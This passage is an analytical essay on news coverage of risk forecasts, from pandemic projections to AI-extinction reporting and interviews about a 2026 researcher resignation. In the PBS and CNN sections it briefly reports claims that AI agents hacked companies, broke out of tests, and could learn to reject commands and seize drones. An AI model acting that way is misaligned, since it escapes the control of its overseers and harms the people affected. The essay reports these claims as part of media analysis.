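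The estimates differed so much largely because the experts assumed different viruses. The WHO based its figure on the fairly mild pandemic of 1957. Minkel's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* reported a study of what the much deadlier 1918 virus would do today, and its text gave a figure of at least 62 million deaths. A reporter could have explained most of this in one sentence by saying that the next pandemic would kill several million people if it resembled 1957's and 60 million or more if it resembled 1918's. Nobody could say which was more likely. "We can't predict what a virus we've never seen will do," the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* (2005).

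Nabarro's range was an estimate of how many people would die if a pandemic came, so the absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the range was too high. People often remember H5N1 as a false alarm because it did not cause a human pandemic in the years that followed.

### The 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, when Ebola was spreading quickly in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In it, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone, the two worst-hit countries, would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease and people did not change their behaviour. They also thought that officials were missing many cases, so they compared the number of hospital beds that patients should have been using, according to the model,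 with experts' estimates of the number in use. This gave a correction factor of 2.5, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) ran the headline "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", but the CDC had not predicted this, and the article itself reported that the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic. Meltzer and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments delivered the help they had already promised. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, more accurately called the figure a worst-case scenario, although strictly it described what would happen if current trends continued. The day after the CDC released the projection, Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014) observed that the agency's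 caveats generally appeared much further down the page than the figure.

Medical Xpress (2014) reported that by November Frieden was telling the US Senate that the projections would not come true. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the original projection with the cases reported by 27 December. The model had projected about 226,000 cases in Liberia, which reported 8,012, and about 7,600 in Sierra Leone, which reported 9,409. The projection was about 28 times the reported count for Liberia and about a fifth too low for Sierra Leone.

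### Judging a forecast that people act on

A forecast is self-defeating if people who hear it act in ways that stop it from coming true. *Ebola in West Africa*, the CDC's own account of its work, credits the worst-case scenarios with helping set off a massive international response. If that is right, the small number of cases in Liberia could be evidence that the warning worked.

The projection was also conditional on nothing changing, and a great deal changed. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists new treatment units, home care kits and community education. A low total in January therefore could not refute the projection, just as a patient's recovery after taking medicine does not refute a doctor who said the illness would be fatal without it.

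But a forecaster can defend a bad forecast in the same way. A forecaster who can always reply "you listened to me" never has to admit a mistake, so reporters need other ways to check the forecast.

One way to test a forecast is to look at a period before anyone could respond to it. Meltzer and colleagues fitted their Ebola model to data up to late August and compared it with cases reported about two weeks later. It was 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. That is a good result, but the projection ran for nearly five months, long enough for a small error in the epidemic's estimated speed to become a large error in the number of cases. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August. That becomes about 400,000 by 20 January if cases double every 20 days, but about 78,000 if they double every 30 days. The team acknowledged the problem and suggested that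 limiting such projections to about three months might be more appropriate.

The CDC's update puts the peak of Liberia's epidemic, about 600 cases a week, in mid-September. The projection came out on 23 September, so its publication can't explain why cases stopped rising there, though the response it encouraged may have made them fall faster. Other modellers were already unsure where the epidemic was heading. In November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) showed that different models produced different forecasts for Liberia.

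This evidence doesn't show that Meltzer and colleagues were wrong about what would have happened if Liberians had kept burying the dead and nursing the sick as before, but it does suggest that Liberians were never likely to do so. People who see their neighbours dying of Ebola tend to change their behaviour, even if no one publishes a model. The projection was useful to officials deciding how many beds to build, because it showed that each month's delay would roughly triple the number of new cases a day at the peak. But headlines treated it as a forecast of what would happen, and it was a poor one. They could have included the condition in the same space, as in "Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases without more help".

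### Did journalists hype swine flu?

The H1N1 virus, or swine flu, emerged in Mexico in spring 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. That summer Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, gave a best case of 3,100 British deaths and a worst case of 65,000. Fewer than 500 people died in Britain. *The Guardian* put the 65,000 figure in a headline, but reporting the full range would also have misled readers, because even the best case was more than six times the actual toll. Later estimates of the worldwide toll range from about 150,000 to 575,000 deaths, comparable to an ordinary flu season.

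Hilton and Hunt (2010), in *UK newspapers' representations of the 2009–10 outbreak of swine flu*, expected to find that the press had exaggerated the threat, because focus group members had said so. They searched eight national newspapers from March 2009 to February 2010 and found 5,647 articles that mentioned the virus. They kept the 2,374 in which it was the subject of more than half the text, and left out letters and television listings. Coders recorded which of 44 themes each article mentioned. They also rated its headline and its overall tone, each as "alarmist" if it could make readers anxious, "reassuring" if it could calm them, or neither. A second reading of 250 articles gave an agreement score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

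Coders rated 86.2% of the articles neutral, and Hilton and Hunt concluded there was little evidence of hype. But among the articles that did have a tone, alarmist ones outnumbered reassuring ones by about two or three to one in every quarter of the year. The share of alarmist articles was highest, at 15.3%, in the last quarter, when it was already clear that the pandemic was mild. Newspapers had nearly stopped covering it by then, so that share was only about 23 articles.

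Klemm, Das and Hartmann (2016), in *Swine flu and hype*, reviewed published content analyses of H1N1 coverage from around the world. They looked for three signs of dramatisation: a very large volume of coverage, content that stressed the threat and neglected how people could protect themselves, and an alarming tone. They found the first two, but the studies contradicted each other on tone.

Studies from four countries show how far such results can differ. Vasterman and Ruigrok (2013) analysed Dutch newspapers and television from April to December 2009, and *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016) gives the share of messages in that study that were alarming. *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* (Husemann and Fischer, 2015) counted 15,353 newspaper articles but coded only 140 in detail. *Communicating uncertainty* covers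 353 stories on Australian television.

| Coverage | What the coders judged | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British newspapers | Tone of 2,374 whole articles | 86% neutral | Hilton and Hunt |
| German newspapers | Fear appeals in 140 articles | 10.7% had them | Husemann and Fischer |
| Dutch newspapers and television | Separate messages | 74% alarming | Reintjes and colleagues |
| Australian television | 3,086 separate statements | 63% on how serious the virus was | *Communicating uncertainty* |

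National differences may explain some of the gap between 86% neutral and 74% alarming, but the coding rules probably matter more. If an article contains an alarming sentence about deaths and a calm one about mild symptoms, a coder who rates the whole article may well call it neutral, while a coder who rates each message will count the alarming one. Labels can also mislead. The category behind the Australian 63% sounds like a measure of alarm, but it included 151 statements meant to calm viewers, and its largest part was the latest number of infections and deaths.

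Hilton and Hunt do not disagree with the review about the volume of coverage. They call it immense and suggest that the public sensed hype because there was so much of it. The New Madrid coverage had worked in a similar way, as one accurate article after another reminded readers of the predicted date.

"Hype" also implies that journalists said more than they had good reason to, and counting alarming messages can't show this without something to compare them with. Vasterman and Ruigrok compared Dutch coverage with its sources and found it alarming, but about as alarming as the experts and officials it quoted. A different European study, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found that newspapers stressed risk more than official press releases did. If the Dutch result is typical, reporters passed the forecasts on fairly faithfully, and the best way to prevent the scare would have been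 to improve the forecasts.

### "Worry about the flu"

Reporters who follow official sources closely will also tend to be calm when officials are calm. Klemm, Das and Hartmann (2019), in *Changed priorities ahead*, interviewed 22 journalists and editors in Germany and Finland who had covered outbreaks. Many said that during a health crisis they acted less as watchdogs and cooperated more with the authorities. Specialist reporters found it easier than general reporters to stay critical while cooperating.

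In late January 2020, BuzzFeed News ran an article headlined "Don't Worry About The Coronavirus. Worry About The Flu." *The Washington Post* told Americans to "get a grippe" because flu was a much bigger threat for now. Vox asked on Twitter whether the virus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No", then deleted the tweet in March. Academics also compared the virus with flu. In *Is reporting of the coronavirus producing viral panic?*, Wenham and colleagues pointed out that the average British person was much more likely at the time to catch flu than the coronavirus.

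The comparison with flu was accurate in January, but it gave readers almost no information about what to expect by March. Seasonal flu kills between 290,000 and 650,000 people a year, and the coronavirus had killed a few hundred by the end of January. But flu infections rise and fall within a fairly familiar range each year, while coronavirus infections were growing exponentially. On 31 January, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung estimated in *The Lancet* that infections in Wuhan had been doubling roughly every six days. At that rate, 100 infections become about 100,000 in two months.

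In fairness to these reporters, the same arithmetic had produced the CDC's forecast of 550,000 Ebola cases, and in January nobody could be sure it would not fail again. Doctors could not yet say how many mild infections they were missing, so the death rate might have been much lower than it looked. In 2003 health workers had stopped SARS, a related virus, after about 8,000 cases. An editor could also remember SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola as four alarms in a row that had fallen far short of the worst forecasts. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if one such alarm in five led to a global disaster, a run of four without one would happen 41% of the time.

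By the end of January 2020, though, doctors knew that the virus spread from person to person, it had overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan, the Chinese government had locked down the city of 11 million people, and the WHO had declared an international emergency. Reporters could not have known that more than a million Americans would die, but they had no basis for telling readers that it would not happen. They could have written, without hindsight, that flu was killing more people than the new virus and that nobody yet knew whether that would still be true in the spring.

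### How the early alarm appeared in the news

Newspapers published early warnings from some experts. On 28 January, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, both former US health officials, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the government should act at once to prevent an American epidemic. On 2 February, *The New York Times* reported that experts thought the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, told the paper that it would almost certainly become one, but that he did not know whether it would be catastrophic.

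So the people forecasting a pandemic in early February were probably not a minority among infectious disease specialists. They probably were among politicians and columnists, and a reader's impression depended on which group a story quoted. Journalists treated alarm from people outside medicine differently. On 13 February the technology site Recode described Silicon Valley firms that had banned handshakes, under a headline describing the industry as "terrified". Readers had no particular reason to trust investors about a virus, but a story about nervous investors could make the danger itself seem like a quirk of theirs.

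By the end of the month some journalists were challenging the flu comparison. After President Trump said the virus was "a little bit like the flu", *Why it's too early to compare COVID-19 with the flu* (AllSides, 2020) reported that officials seemed to be playing down the threat.

These headlines became famous because they looked wrong in hindsight. To find out how common the comparison was, researchers would have to take a fixed sample of stories and record who made it, whether they meant current deaths or future risk, and whether the reporter questioned it.

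A journalism scholar writing in The Conversation (2020) tracked almost 100 newspapers from 12 January to 13 February and found 9,387 stories about the outbreak, of which 1,066 (11.4%) used "fear" or a related word. The same papers published 488 stories about seasonal flu that did not mention the coronavirus, and 37 of those (7.6%) mentioned fear. The scholar called this a sharp contrast and worried that the coverage reflected public fear more than the spread of the virus, but the difference in percentages is fairly small. Counting words also groups very different stories together. Several, for example, quoted the prime minister of Singapore warning that fear could make people panic.

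The bigger difference was in the volume of coverage, which rose very quickly. The French newspaper *Le Monde* published two articles on the virus in the first half of January and 67 on 16 March alone, according to *Spread of awareness of COVID-19*. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* reports that, in a sample of American newspapers and network news, the virus accounted for 10% or less of daily stories before early March and over 40% by the middle of the month. Project Information Literacy notes that President Trump's impeachment trial, bushfires in Australia and the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant overshadowed the early reports in January.

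Coverage can increase without giving readers more information about the disease. In *Topic Analysis of Traditional and Social Media News Coverage*, Chipidza, Akbaripourdibazar and colleagues (2021) sorted 3,271 newspaper articles and 40 cable news transcripts from 4 to 12 March by topic, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. Readers still had time to prepare that week, but most of the dominant topics were not about health, and politics and the economy took up much of the space.

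### What coders can count

Content analysis could settle some of the questions these cases leave open by showing what journalists emphasised. Coders could count how many stories that mentioned 150 million bird flu deaths also gave the 5 million figure, or how often the forecast of 1.4 million Ebola cases appeared in the same paragraph as its condition. They can also examine sources. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* identified the academics whom 12 British newspapers quoted on swine flu and examined their competing interests.

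Coders cannot tell from an article what its readers believed. Hilton and Hunt's coders found British swine flu coverage mostly neutral, but many members of the focus groups in *Public views of the uk media and government reaction* called it scaremongering, and some said the amount of early coverage had made them anxious. By contrast, King's College London's *Public 'reassured' by swine flu media coverage* (2010) describes 36 telephone surveys of more than 38,000 people, from which researchers concluded that advertising and news coverage had reduced worry and encouraged hand-washing. Calmer people may simply have paid more attention to the news, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press terrified the country.

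Coders also cannot tell from the text whether the emphasis was right, because that depends on how likely the danger was at the time and how bad it would have been. A researcher who counted comparisons to flu in February 2020 coverage would get the same number whether the virus later killed millions of people or died out like SARS.

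## Studies of news coverage of AI risk

Researchers have run similar counts on news about AI, and the results so far suggest that little of it concerns extinction. The clearest figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which collected English-language stories published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find the 16,312 stories that reported some harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these stories, harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related harms, mostly to do with privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%.

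The 7.24% is a share of stories about harm, and most of the 42,853 AI articles the team started with reported no harm. If none of those articles mentioned existential risk, it featured in about 2.8% of AI coverage. The category also included loss of control over AI leading to war, so the share that mentioned extinction itself was probably smaller.

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories the team kept, after it dropped six others in which GPT-4o missed too many examples. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same summaries in a clearly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept the team from downloading about three-quarters of the articles it wanted. The sample therefore probably under-represents subscription newspapers, which published some of the best-known pieces about extinction.

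The subject was rarer still before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published from July 2021 to June 2022. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, though 9% raised an unforeseen risk or the idea of AI as a runaway train. The tone was cautious, with more than half the articles describing AI's technical shortcomings, and 90% focused on the present. "Superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used the word tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

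The launch of ChatGPT greatly increased the amount of AI news. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 peer-reviewed studies, two of which found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after the launch as in the six months before. Even if extinction's share of the coverage had stayed the same, the number of stories about it would have grown about sixfold. People who remember extinction suddenly being everywhere in 2023 may therefore be right, even if it appeared in only 7% of stories about harm.

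The most recent count is from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to businesses. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 outlets in 45 markets. The share of negative articles rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, but opportunities still outnumbered risks by two to one. "AI as an existential threat" was one of 16 storylines CARMA tracked and was not among the top four. Loss of human oversight, the leading risk in 2025, fell behind more immediate dangers such as cybercrime and misinformation.

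All these samples end before September 2026, when, according to Axios, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Extinction may have made up a much larger share of coverage that autumn, but nobody appears to have published a count.

### How outlets treat the danger

In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the harm stories from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned it most often, in about 9% of their stories, and African outlets least often.

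*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, looked more closely at political differences. It used the same news database and dates as the first, but only for the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories, and matched the researchers' own coding much better than in the first study. The emphasis varied by country, with social, economic and environmental harms appearing in 45% of South African articles but only 25% of Israeli ones.

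The seven categories did not include extinction. The closest, safety failures and limitations, appeared in 20% of American articles, but that figure combines very different fears. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. The team gave examples of this contrast but did not count how often it occurred, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. Extinction probably appeals somewhat more to outlets on the right, but the evidence for a large partisan divide is weak.

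João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. This finding is compatible with the 7%, because a comparison can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small share of articles.

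They also found that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable, though its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. Treating AI's impact as unavoidable can also distort extinction forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence. A reporter who assumes that somebody will build it leaves out the choice they want readers to consider.

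In the master's thesis *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used word-counting software on 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets to test whether the language of AI stories had darkened, as it should have if the press had turned to panic. The tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, but language about the future became more positive. Neither measure showed a reliable overall change after ChatGPT's launch. That comparison covered only the month before the launch and the month after, however, so it could not detect alarm that built up in the spring of 2023. Word counts also don't show whether a reporter quoted a frightening sentence to endorse it or to rebut it.

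### Panic or hype

Two criticisms of AI reporting seem to contradict each other. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the press bombarded the public with fatalistic headlines and neglected the movements behind the warnings. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and reporters often take their claims at face value.

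Weiss-Blatt's examples include *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity", and a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Weiss-Blatt chose the cover because it was alarming, so the headline study is a fairer sample of coverage. But a headline that isn't positive may be about students cheating in exams rather than extinction.

Nielsen relies on wider samples. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A Canadian team found few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage with an economic focus. Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research came before the chatbot boom, and that early British headlines about chatbots were closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes.

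Later counts support Nielsen on who gets quoted, although each one measured something different.

| Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British news, 2018 | Different sources | 33% | Nielsen |
| Three American dailies, 2021–22 | Articles citing someone from a company | 75% | Vicsek and colleagues |
| World news, first half of 2026 | Leading groups of commentators | 55% chief executives and other senior executives | Sanchis |

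In the 2026 count, academics made up 14% of the commentators, and campaign groups and think tanks together made up 3%. These figures suggest that advocates of AI safety do not dominate AI news as a whole.

In the American dailies, 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of the articles that cited no such people. But 38% of the *New York Times* articles that relied only on interested parties stressed the costs, because the reporters added criticism of their own, compared with 7% of such articles in *The Wall Street Journal*.

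Both critics can be right, because they are mostly describing different stories. Product launches and business news make up much of the coverage, while warnings of extinction are few but may attract far more readers. Weiss-Blatt quotes a *Guardian* writer who said that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. If every existential-risk story in the 27-country sample had attracted five times as many readers as each of the other stories about harm, that 7.24% of stories would have received about 28% of the readers. One pair of articles is weak evidence for the multiplier, but the example shows how much a topic's share of readers can differ from its share of articles. Coders also give a magazine cover the same weight as a short item on an inside page.

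According to Nielsen, Weiss-Blatt also complains that stories about extinction divert attention from present harms. The strongest form of this claim is hard to believe, since stories about harms to society outnumbered those about existential risk by seven to one. Extinction stories may still have reduced coverage of those harms, but none of these studies tested this, which would require checking whether reports on discrimination, for example, became rarer in weeks when extinction was in the news.

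### When a company gives the warning

An extinction warning can also be a form of hype. *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes the view that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to sound all-powerful yet responsible.

Studies of tone can't test the idea that executives' warnings are advertising. Vicsek and colleagues reserved the word "hype" for grand positive expectations and classed dangers as costs, so under their rules an executive's warning would make an article look less like hype. If the warning was advertising, it should make the article look more like hype.

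The question matters because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives such warnings and is one of the most quoted people in the industry. Among the ten leading voices on AI that Sanchis tracked in early 2026, he ranked third with 17% of mentions, behind Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies had risen from 4% in 2025 to 17%. Sanchis attributes this rise to the company's public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls, which made its long-standing safety message more convincing. The message helped the company's image, but that doesn't show that Amodei was insincere or mistaken.

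The publicity theory explains warnings from executives better than warnings from people with no commercial interest in AI. In the American dailies, 56% of articles that cited former company employees mainly stressed AI's costs, compared with 30% of those that cited current company or business figures. The gap may be partly due to reporters seeking out former employees when they are already writing a critical story. People have also warned about technologies they helped create before. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and its editor, John Mecklin, told CJR that the AI warnings would be useful if they got governments to take the possible dangers seriously.

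A reporter can cover this without guessing at the executive's motives. The executive has made one claim about what the system can do or soon will do, and another about what would happen as a result. Outsiders can often test the first claim, and an executive who wants the public to accept the second should be willing to let them.

### Who pays for the warnings, and for the reporting

Weiss-Blatt also says that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made possible hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and complains that journalists rarely mentioned them. "Rarely" is Weiss-Blatt's impression, since nobody seems to have counted the mentions.

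Weiss-Blatt gives reporters mostly sensible advice, which is to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. For example, when the Future of Life Institute lobbies for strict AI laws, readers would benefit from knowing that it received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Readers can also better judge how independent several experts' opinions are if they know the experts come from the same small community, which was Goldman's point about the guru and the disciples.

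But funding is better evidence of how a view spread than of whether it is true. It also doesn't easily explain why so many of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed took the danger seriously, since few of them had thought extensively about the subject. Weiss-Blatt directs these questions about money at people who warn of disaster, but they apply equally to executives and employees who own shares in AI companies. The counts of sources show that reporters quote industry far more often than they quote campaigners.

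The two camps also overlap. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, as saying that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If Habryka is right, a company executive who talks to reporters about extinction may be both an industry source and someone shaped by the movement that Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to identify.

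News organizations also have conflicts of interest. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI at established outlets, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz funds. AI companies also pay publishers. In 2024 OpenAI signed licensing deals with the *Financial Times* and with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time.

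These ties don't necessarily explain differences in coverage. In 2021–22, two years before the News Corp deal, *The Wall Street Journal* already mainly stressed AI's benefits in 58% of its AI articles, compared with 38% for *The New York Times* and 29% for *The Washington Post*. The deal can't have caused that difference, and a business newspaper may simply write more about business uses. None of these studies compared a newsroom's AI stories before and after it accepted money, which would be a better test.

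### What nobody has counted

The counts reveal little about the quality of the extinction stories. No published study appears to have recorded how often such stories give a probability, name the person who estimated it, include the deadline and conditions, or report what share of experts agree. The figures on who gets quoted cover AI news in general, so they can't show whether extinction stories rely on executives, academics or campaigners.

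In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) noted that earlier research had examined how the media portray AI in general but not existential risk specifically. Horváthová closely read selected British news articles from important moments in the debate to identify who promotes the idea of existential risk from AI and whose views are missing. Close reading can reveal assumptions that a coding sheet would miss, but it can't show how common they are.

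Sanguinetti also found that only four of the 55 studies analysed images, although a picture of the Terminator may affect readers more than a careful paragraph beneath it. Only one study surveyed the journalists who wrote the stories, and hardly any connected coverage to what the public believed. Weiss-Blatt has complained that research on news coverage misses organised creators and influencers, according to the newsletter listing in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. The objection is fair because someone who follows AI mainly through online videos may see a very different mix of coverage from the one in newspapers.

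Researchers could fill some of these gaps with little work by hand-coding a random 300 of the roughly 1,180 articles in the 27-country sample that GPT-4o labelled as covering existential risk. That would be enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, what proportion attribute a probability to a named person or give the number of experts who agree. The coders would need to distinguish articles that report survey results from those that only include a phrase like "some experts disagree", which gives readers almost no information about how many experts hold each view.

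A study of false balance in this coverage would need to record exactly which claim each story covers. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a documentary of false balance for putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky. The accusation is fair if the pairing suggests that half of experts consider extinction nearly certain, but not if the subject is whether AI could cause extinction at all.

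## Interviews with people who predict extinction from AI

Many viewers learn about forecasts of extinction from a few minutes of television, but counts of AI news can't show how journalists question the people who make them. The standard work on how journalists question interviewees is *The News Interview* (2002), in which the sociologists Steven Clayman and John Heritage examined transcripts of British and American broadcasts line by line.

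Interviewers are supposed to stay neutral and to challenge their guests. Clayman and Heritage found that interviewers do both mainly by sticking to questions and attributing criticism to others, as in "Critics say this is a marketing stunt". They also avoid responses such as "oh" and "right", which in ordinary conversation suggest that the listener accepts what the speaker said. Clayman and Heritage call this "neutralism" to distinguish it from real neutrality, because an interviewer can do all of it and still favour one side.

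Interviewers can favour a side by building assumptions into a question. An interviewer who asks "Why are the companies ignoring the danger?" assumes that there is a danger and that the companies are ignoring it. A guest who disagrees has to dispute the question before answering it, which can look evasive. "Isn't this just marketing?" is a negative question, and Heritage found that guests often respond to such questions as if the interviewer had stated an opinion.

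An interviewer can truthfully introduce the same guest as a scientist, a campaigner or a former employee, and usually picks the description that explains why the audience should listen. Goldman's novice, who can't follow the technical argument, may have little else by which to judge the guest.

Interviewers also usually question experts and witnesses more gently than public figures. The media scholar Martin Montgomery distinguishes interviews that hold public figures to account from those in which experts explain something or witnesses describe what they have seen. Someone who predicts extinction from AI may be an expert on the technology, a witness to what colleagues say in private and a campaigner for a policy. An interviewer who asks only gentle questions does not test the case for that policy.

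### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had already given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives.

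Two days later, the post had over 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with posts about earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Lichtenberg also wrote of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

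More senior people had given much the same warning before, so the argument doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg points out that the public had turned against data centres by September. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

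Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI.

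Three Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic over military AI, so he was not a disinterested critic.

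Coxon's most famous sentence is about what AI developers believe. He was well placed to know this, and colleagues confirmed that they held these beliefs. One more researcher's opinion adds little evidence about whether the beliefs are right. Journalists often failed to separate the two questions. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported that Coxon himself believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade "without regulation". He may well believe that, but the sentence TMZ was quoting was about other people's beliefs and did not include the condition.

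### Seven minutes on PBS

On 9 September Geoff Bennett of PBS News Hour discussed the warning with Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon. The transcript, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), shows how much of the essential information viewers got in seven minutes.

| What viewers need to know | What they heard on PBS |
|---|---|
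| Probability | "Roughly 10 percent", attributed to Coxon |
| Evidence | AI agents had hacked other companies |
| Mechanism | AI improves itself, learns to reject commands and takes control of drones or robots |
| Strongest objection | AI companies benefit from raising alarms |
| Coxon's interests | He has left the industry, so he has nothing to gain |
| Remedy | A slowdown agreed by the United States, China and others |

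Bennett and Ramkumar explained the mechanism fairly well for the time they had. Bennett made clear that nobody was talking about a chatbot out to kill people, and Ramkumar said the researchers were not necessarily claiming the probability was high.

They handled the 10% figure worse. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but Ramkumar paraphrased this as "We think", which turned one scientist's estimate into a group's. Two questions later, Bennett attributed the figure to Coxon. A viewer could easily have concluded that several people had arrived at 10% independently, when it came from one post by Hubinger. Bennett also didn't ask how anyone had arrived at it.

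Bennett used the method that Clayman and Heritage describe when he said "there are people who suggest" that the industry raises alarms for its own benefit. He did not use it when he discussed regulation, saying in his own voice that regulating too aggressively stifles innovation. He also said, "Risks are undeniable for sure." Ramkumar had just been talking about AI systems hacking companies, which nobody disputes happened. But viewers heard the same word, "risks", used for the possibility that AI could cause extinction, which many people dispute.

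A stronger objection than the one about motives is that engineers will fix faults as they find them, long before any system becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. A sceptic could argue this and still accept that Coxon is sincere and that AI models have broken out of tests. Coxon would probably reply that self-improving AI could advance too quickly for engineers to keep up. Viewers would have learned more from that exchange than from a discussion of who profits, but Bennett would have needed Coxon or another researcher in the studio.

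### CNN, CBS and Fox

Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN the same day. Coxon said that today's AI was not a threat to civilisation, but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving. Audiences need to know this to understand a deadline only a few years away. NDTV reported that Hubinger had also written that the risk from present models was low.

Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were "lip service", and Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". He gave a fuller answer in a television clip transcribed in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, saying that his former colleagues felt compelled to race because they did not trust their rivals to build the technology safely, and that they would love an international body to set a reasonable pace.

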